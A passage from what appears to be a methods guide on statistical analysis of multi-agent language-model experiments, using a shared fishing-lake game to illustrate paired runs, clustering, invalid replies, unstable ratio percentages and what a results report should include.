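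Pairing the runs can reduce the error. Each run of the original game gets a partner run of the control version with the same wording, agent names and speaking order, and the experimenter analyses the differences within pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to:

√(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 5) = 5

The 95% interval is then about 10 to 30 tons. Pairing helps less if the matched conditions have little effect on the catch. Hu and colleagues paired games by deck when they tested their Hanabi agents with people, because some decks are much harder than others. For each deck, one person played with the Other-Play agent and another played with a standard agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

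#### Counting runs, not agents

The five agents in a lake respond to one another and share the same fish, so their catches aren't independent. If the average catch per agent has a standard deviation of 30 tons across runs, a standard error of 5 tons requires 36 runs of each version, and halving that error requires 144. Treating the 180 agents in 36 runs as independent would make the standard error appear to be only 2.2 tons and shrink the interval for the motive gap to about 14 to 26 tons.

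*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) shows that interaction can even change how copies of a model behave outside the task. After copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. Producing a similar amount of text without interacting caused part of the shift. Zheng and colleagues therefore count each interacting group as one result.

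Very small experiments can't give strong evidence, however large the gap between the groups. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even if all three control runs beat all three original runs, a test that compares the actual division with all the others gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each group, the lowest possible value is about 0.03.

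Games between language models may need far more runs than ordinary benchmarks do. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten open-weight models on five single-round games. The number of model differences they could detect kept rising until about 150 runs per pairing. Earlier work on question-answering tests, by contrast, found that about five repetitions made scores much more stable. The lake may need a different number, so a small pilot would help estimate how much the catch varies.

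Runs that use the same wording may also produce similar results. The analysis should account for this clustering, because ignoring clustering made the standard error about three times too small in one of Miller's examples.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to reduce noise. Suppose an agent asks for 10 tons in 60% of samples and 20 tons in the rest. At a temperature of zero, it might ask for 10 tons every time. The results would vary less, but the agent would appear more restrained than it is at the original temperature.

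#### Replies that the software can't read

The experimenter also has to decide how to handle invalid answers. A confused agent will look restrained if the software records a catch of zero, or greedy if it records 25 tons. Han and colleagues gave agents two more attempts and then recorded a defection, limiting how often this could happen to 2%. Invalid answers can bias the motive gap if they are more common in one version of the game, as they were when Liao and colleagues changed the objective of their negotiation game.

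### Percentages of a small loss

In the lake experiment, the total loss is 100 − 60 = 40 tons, so the motive gap of 20 tons accounts for half of it. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio that Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, gives an uncertainty range of about 18% to 75% for that share.

The problem gets much worse when the total loss is small. Suppose a better model scores 96 tons with a shared reward and 92 in the original game, again with standard errors of 5. The motive gap is 4 tons out of a total loss of 8, which is also half. But small errors in W_mixed change the percentage dramatically:

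| Measured W_mixed | Motive gap | Total loss | Motive gap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| 92 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 98 | −2 | 2 | −100% |

All four values of W_mixed are within about one standard error of 92. The share is unstable because W_mixed affects both the gap and the loss, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error. Fieller's method gives an interval that includes every percentage. Franz explains that this happens when the data can't rule out a denominator of zero, and that methods that always give a finite interval can then be badly wrong.

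The gap in tons is still meaningful, with an interval of about −10 to 18. A report should give losses in the game's own units and add percentages only if the total loss is clearly above zero.

### What to report

Suppose the experimenter also ran a single controller, which scored 95 tons with a standard error of 2. The main results could then look like this:

| Quantity | Tons per agent (invented) | 95% interval |
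|---|---|---|
| Best possible (W*) | 100 | Calculated exactly |
| Single controller (W_one) | 95 | 91 to 99 |
| Shared reward (W_shared) | 80 | 70 to 90 |
| Individual reward (W_mixed) | 60 | 50 to 70 |
| Controller loss | 5 | 1 to 9 |
| Coordination loss | 15 | 4 to 26 |
| Motive gap | 20 | 6 to 34 |

The report should also state:

- the exact model versions, their settings, and whether agents played with copies or strangers
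- the full prompts for both versions, with every difference marked
- the payoff formula, and how the experimenter calculated welfare and W*
- the number of independent runs, and whether the experimenter paired them
- the results of all four combinations of payoff rule and stated goal
- the motive gap for each wording, including any that gave an inconvenient result
- the results of the checks with known answers
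- the share of invalid replies in each version, and how the software handled them

Very different behaviour can produce the same average. A mean of 60 tons could come from groups that all caught about 60, or from an equal mix of groups that caught 100 and groups that emptied the lake at once and caught 20. In the second case, the main question is why some groups collapsed. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, found that teams of learning agents with nearly identical scores could differ substantially in how often they chose the same task or left members idle. For the lake, the report could include the month each stock collapsed, how unequal the catches were, and how often agents broke quotas they had agreed to.

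The conclusions should be no broader than the tests behind them. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" for this purpose, which matches each claim to the evidence that the claim holds when the set-up changes. If the lake experimenter tested only copies of one model with one wording, the 20-ton gap is a result for that model and prompt only, and other models might have a much larger gap or none.
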